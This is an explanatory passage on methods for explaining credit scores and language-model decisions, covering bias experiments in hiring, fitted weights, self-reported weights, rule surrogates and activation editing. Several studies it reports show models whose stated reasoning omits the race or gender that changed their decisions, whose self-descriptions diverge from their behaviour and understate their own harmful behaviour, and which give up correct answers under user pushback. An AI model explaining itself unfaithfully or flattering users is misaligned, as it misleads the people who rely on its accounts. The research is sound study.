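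The table shows how many points each criterion is worth but not why. Points in a credit score normally reflect how well people with similar data paid in the past. Somebody who has just moved can see that this affects their score, but not whether recent movers default more often or whether the criterion partly stands in for something else, such as youth or low income. To find out, an analyst would need SCHUFA's data on past borrowers. Importance scores would not help much, because they too describe how a model uses a variable, not whether that use is justified.

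The table also doesn't show how accurate the score is. A convincing test would measure how well the old and new scores each separated borrowers who later defaulted from those who did not, using the same borrowers for both and giving separate figures for groups such as young adults and recent immigrants. If the new score did about as well with twelve criteria as the old one did with 250, this would support the case for interpretable models. If it did worse, some reliable borrowers would be refused credit or charged higher interest rates because of the simpler score.

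Finally, the table explains the score but not the bank's decision. A bank may combine SCHUFA's points with the customer's income and its own records, and apply a cut-off that it doesn't publish. Someone with 650 points can verify every point but would have to ask the bank whether 660 would have been enough.

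## General explanations of decisions made by language models

SCHUFA can publish a points table because it decided in advance which twelve facts count. An employer that uses a language model to read CVs has no such list, and the model's input is the whole document. A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text from huge amounts of it, so it can answer almost any question in words, including whether to interview a candidate. If the three-variable lender replaced its form with a letter, an applicant might write that she had been staying with her sister since March and had a little money put by. An analyst would have to decide whether this counts as a recent move and as savings, and the letter's length, spelling and tone might also affect the decision.

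The instructions are also part of the input. An employer who adds a sentence asking for only outstanding candidates changes the decision rule without changing the network. The same network may mark essays or sort insurance claims for other customers. A general explanation therefore has to be specific to one language model, one set of instructions and one task. Answers can also vary from run to run, so researchers either switch off the randomness or ask each question several times.

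### Sensitivity analysis with rewritten texts

For a language model, sensitivity analysis is an experiment with texts that are identical except for a few chosen facts. A factorial experiment tests every combination of those facts. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) describes such an experiment, done at Anthropic with Claude 2.0, which the company has since replaced. The researchers used a language model to write 96 templates for yes/no decisions, such as whether to grant a visa, a mortgage or parole, and kept 70 after checking them by hand. Each template had blanks for age, gender and race. Nine ages, three genders and five racial groups make 135 combinations, so there were 9,450 texts. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person described.

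The researchers recorded p, the probability that Claude 2.0 assigned to "yes", and converted it to

score = ln(p / (1 − p))

They then used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic raised or lowered this score, compared with a 60-year-old white man. A rise of 1 turns a probability of 50% into 73%, but 95% into only 98%. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, but was less favourable to people over 60. The racial differences were smaller when only a name hinted at race. Adding a statement that discrimination was illegal removed most of the differences.

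Tamkin and colleagues warned that their texts were only a paragraph long, while real users might submit whole CVs or medical records. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used simple settings with instructions against bias, and they too found almost no gap between the interview rates of otherwise identical Black and white candidates. They then kept the instructions and added details that a real employer might supply: the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a demand for candidates in the top 10%. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

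The details interacted in ways that would have been hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they were given a description of Meta's culture and answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, and came back when the employer also wanted only the top 10%. Removing every phrase about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones.

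A Sobol′ index also depends on the inputs an analyst tests, but for a credit model the analyst has a list of variables. Nobody can list every detail of an employer's instructions that might change the effect of race, so a small effect in artificial texts is weak evidence about a particular employer's system. To measure the effect in its own system, the employer would have to repeat the experiment with its own instructions and realistic CVs.

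The effect also changes between generations of models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, on 24,024 pairs of fictional candidates for real American job openings. The candidates in each pair differed only in their names, one typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted candidates with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. An employer's published explanation could thus become false when its supplier updates the model. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender, but the test used one fixed prompt with short profiles and one-word answers, so a longer and more realistic prompt might still produce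 a gap.

An average gap also understates how often a name changes the answer. GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two candidates differently in 1,396 pairs (5.8%), preferring the white-sounding name in 953 and the Black-sounding name in 443. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, treated them differently in 15% of pairs, although its average gap was only 3 points. Effects in opposite directions largely cancel out in the average, as they did for the recent move in the loan model. Race may not explain all of these differences, because any change of name might change the answer in a borderline case. Comparing pairs of names from the same racial group would show how often that happens.

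### Fitting weights to a language model's decisions

Researchers can vary many facts at once and estimate an importance score for each by regression. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues did this in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026). They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model that was in use at Malt, the freelance marketplace where they work. They combined skills, experience, daily rate, reputation and other attributes into 10,800 fictional software developers, paired each developer with 16 project descriptions, and asked the model to rate all 172,800 pairs on a ten-point scale. The table shows how much a candidate lost or gained by differing from an ideal European man with a master's degree.

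| Difference from the ideal candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| too little experience | −2.25 |
| no record on the platform | −1.2 |
| very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| wants remote work, but the job is on site | −0.5 |
| bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| female name | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Arabic-sounding name | +0.001 (not significant) |

This looks much like a points table, but SCHUFA calculates its score from its table, whereas these points are an estimate of what Gemini did. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the quality of the estimate as

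R² = 1 − (variance of the errors) / (variance of the scores)

A simple sum accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores, and a random forest, which can represent interactions, accounted for 93%. For this task, then, the language model behaved almost as if it were adding up points for each attribute. The 90% figure depends on the fictional population, in which every combination of attributes was equally common. It might be lower for real profiles, which are less uniform.

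The remaining variation includes some differences between groups. Candidates with Arabic-sounding names lost 0.071 points less than European men for too little experience, but 0.068 more for having no record on the platform. Neither difference is visible in the average effect, which is close to zero, and both are small compared with a penalty of 2.25. Skills and personal characteristics such as gender also counted for more when the model compared candidates side by side than when it rated them one at a time.

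*JudgeProfile* (2026) fits weights to 87 attributes of an answer to explain how language models grade other models' answers. Gemma 4 31B, a recent open model from Google, weighted following instructions above correctness, and its predecessor, Gemma 3 27B, weighted empathy above correctness. For Qwen3.5 4B, a small model from Alibaba, the attributes predicted overall judgments with a score of 77.1%. An additive account can therefore leave much of a model's judgment unexplained, even with a long list of attributes.

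### Asking a model for its weights

Unlike a random forest, a language model can be asked why it refused a loan, but its answer may omit factors that affected the decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed only the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases.

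That experiment tested what a model volunteers. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether a model can state its weights when someone asks for them. Normally nobody knows the true weights, so they trained their own into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two models from 2024:

1. Invent 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice. "Macbeth", for example, always chooses between flats.
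2. Give each decision-maker five random weights between −100 and +100, for attributes such as floor area or ceiling height.
3. For each option, multiply every attribute by its weight and add up the results. The option with the higher total is the correct choice.
4. Train the model on 50 such choices per decision-maker, without ever showing it the weights.
5. Have the model make new choices, and estimate from these the weights it actually uses.
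6. In separate conversations, ask it how heavily it weighs each attribute, and compare its answers with the estimates.

Because the weights were random, the models could not guess them using common sense. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The models also could not infer the weights from their own choices, since they never made choices and stated weights in the same conversation.

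| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| intended weights and weights in use | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| weights in use and stated weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| the same, after training in stating weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| weights in use and stated weights, for new kinds of choice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| the same, after training in stating weights | 0.71 | 0.70 |

When the original models, without the training in step 4, stated weights for the same choices, their answers barely correlated with the weights in use (0.10 and −0.01). The trained models had therefore learned something about their own decisions. For the further training, the researchers showed the models correct statements of the weights for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.74, so its stated weights accounted for about 55% of the variation in its real weights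 instead of 29%. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people describing their own choices is about 0.80.

The last two rows of the table concern weights that nobody had trained into the models, which is the usual situation for an employer using a model, but they are weaker evidence of self-knowledge. If a model uses common sense both to choose a breakfast cereal and to describe what matters in a cereal, its descriptions will match its choices even without self-knowledge.

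Plunkett and colleagues leave open how the models came to state their weights correctly. Training on choices may have stored a matching self-description, which the models could report without examining their own workings. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, praise the experiment's controls but note the same possibility. When they tested other experiments, they found that apparent introspection could come from clues in the input or from a general sensitivity to anything unusual. The difference may matter to a refused applicant if new instructions change the weights, because a stored description might stay the same and would then be wrong.

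*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) is the closest test on newer models, though it did not train them to use particular weights. It used GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral 3 14B, which were fairly recent but have successors or stronger models in the same family. The models chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and named the attribute that had mattered most. The study fitted attribute weights to the choices in 400 such problems and tested them on 100 more. The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the attribute a model named had the largest fitted contribution only 61.0% of the time.

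Some of these mismatches were close calls between two attributes. The named and fitted attributes differed in 42% of cases in the quarter with the narrowest margin, compared with 11% in the quarter with the widest. To find out which account was better, Freedman and Toni deleted one attribute at a time from 314 of the problems where the two differed. Deleting the attribute with the largest fitted contribution changed the choice in 59% of them, and deleting the one the model had named changed it in 36%. The regression was thus the better guide to what drove the decision, though the model's own answer had some value.

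In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve versions of more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, how often they would show particular behaviours in different situations, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects. The models' answers had an average correlation of 0.04 with their real behaviour. On the decision texts of Tamkin and colleagues, the correlation was −0.11. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the average to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves did just as well, at 0.28. The models also gave lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

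These results are consistent with the experiment with Macbeth. Stating five weights for one familiar kind of choice is easier than predicting one's behaviour across many situations, and Blandfort and Pawar used models without special training for their main results. When they did train four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour, so the models partly described how they had behaved before. A lender that copied a language model's account of its weights into a letter to an applicant, without checking the account against the model's decisions, could not know whether it had given the principles "actually applied", as European law requires.

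### Rules and programs that imitate a language model

Surrogates for language models need conditions that make sense for text. A rule about a single word is easy to check but often misses the point, since a question about cutting off heads may come from someone preparing fish. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, extracted rules about broader concepts from two language models that label requests as harmful or harmless. Their method, GloVE, works as follows:

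1. For each request, a second language model proposes concepts that speak for and against each label, such as "distressing imagery" and "culinary context".
2. LIME finds the words in the request that influenced the decision most.
3. Another check removes any concept that these words do not support.
4. The program groups similar concepts from many requests under a common name, and tests whether the name really covers them.
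5. It writes rules in the form "harmful because of A, despite B".

On seven standard sets of requests, the rules agreed with Granite Guardian 3.2, a model from IBM, in 71% to 98% of cases. For Llama Guard 3, a model from Meta, agreement ranged from 57% to 97% on six of the sets. Both are small specialised models from before 2026. The highest figures, 97% or more, overstate how well the method works because they come from HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests. A rule that labelled everything harmful could also score well there. Agreement was lower on several of the sets that mix harmful and harmless requests. An older method that builds rules from individual words did much worse than GloVE on most sets for Granite Guardian, but better on four of the six sets for Llama Guard.

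Applying a rule can require deciding whether a request has a "culinary context", which the researchers leave to a language model. Two people could apply the same rule differently, which is not a problem with a rule about income. In a user study, the rules only marginally improved people's understanding of the model.

A short computer program avoids this vagueness if the inputs are simple. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) recorded 90,000 rock-paper-scissors moves for each of four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open GPT OSS 120B. These were leading models at the time but are no longer the newest. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and improves programs, then searched for Python programs that predicted the moves. It scored each program on how well it predicted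 moves in games it had not been fitted to and on how much effort a person would need to understand the code.

The method produces programs ranging from simple and rough to complicated and accurate. Wang and colleagues compared the simplest programs that predicted about as well as the best ones. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more elaborate record of its opponent's habits than the program for human players did. A list of weights could not give this kind of general insight. They caution that a program may predict a model's moves without working as the model does. Rock-paper-scissors also has only three moves and a complete record of past rounds, so success there does not show that a short program could imitate a model reading CVs.

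### Concepts inside the network

The methods so far treat a language model as a black box, but researchers with access to its internal numbers can look for the variables it has formed for itself. As a network reads a text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. Karvonen and Marks found such directions for race and gender by averaging the activations for texts about two groups and subtracting one average from the other. They then removed the difference while the model was reading a CV:

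v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v is the list of activations, u is the direction for race or gender (scaled to length 1), and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The formula moves every candidate to that midpoint and leaves everything else about v unchanged.

The edit brought the gaps in interview rates below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. This is sensitivity analysis on an internal variable, and it supports the general claim that most of the gap depended on what the models encoded along those directions. The edit also worked when the CV gave no name but mentioned a historically Black college, although the directions came from artificial texts that signalled race through names. The researchers could edit only open models: two versions of Gemma 3, Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small 24B, all now superseded. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points,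 so the edit sometimes affected more than race and gender.

Finding a direction this way requires knowing which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many separate concepts without anyone choosing them in advance, and people then try to name the concepts. *SAE-Audit* (2026) uses these concepts to predict the outcomes of clinical trials from their written plans. Its prediction is a weighted sum, and the five largest terms serve as the explanation. *SAE-Audit* tests whether an explanation is faithful by deleting the passages it cites and comparing the change in the prediction with the change from deleting random passages of the same length. For predictions of whether a trial would be completed, the weighted sum's explanations were more faithful than the reasons two language models wrote for their own predictions. However, the weighted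 sum doesn't explain the language models' predictions, so it is closer to Rudin's proposal to replace the black box than to an explanation of one.

*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) aims to map a whole decision process, with arrows from the text to concepts, between concepts, and from concepts to the decision. The language model under study generates both the concepts and the altered texts needed to work out the arrows, so the analyst does not have to guess the variables. However, a model that never mentions race in its reasoning might also leave race off the map. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) derives rules for attention layers, the parts of a network that combine information from different words. Simple rules described some of the features in these layers reasonably well, but others could not be described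 concisely, as was also true of units in much smaller networks in the 1990s.

Most users of the leading models cannot apply these internal methods, because the companies that run the models give them only text and, at best, the probabilities of a few likely next words. An employer might instead study an open model and assume that the closed one works the same way. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) proposes ways to check that assumption using only these probabilities. One measure compares the two models' predictions, and another compares how much each model's prediction changes when the analyst deletes part of the input. The analyst has to recalculate both measures for each dataset and claim, because an open model that matches a closed one on film reviews could still be a poor substitute for it on CVs.
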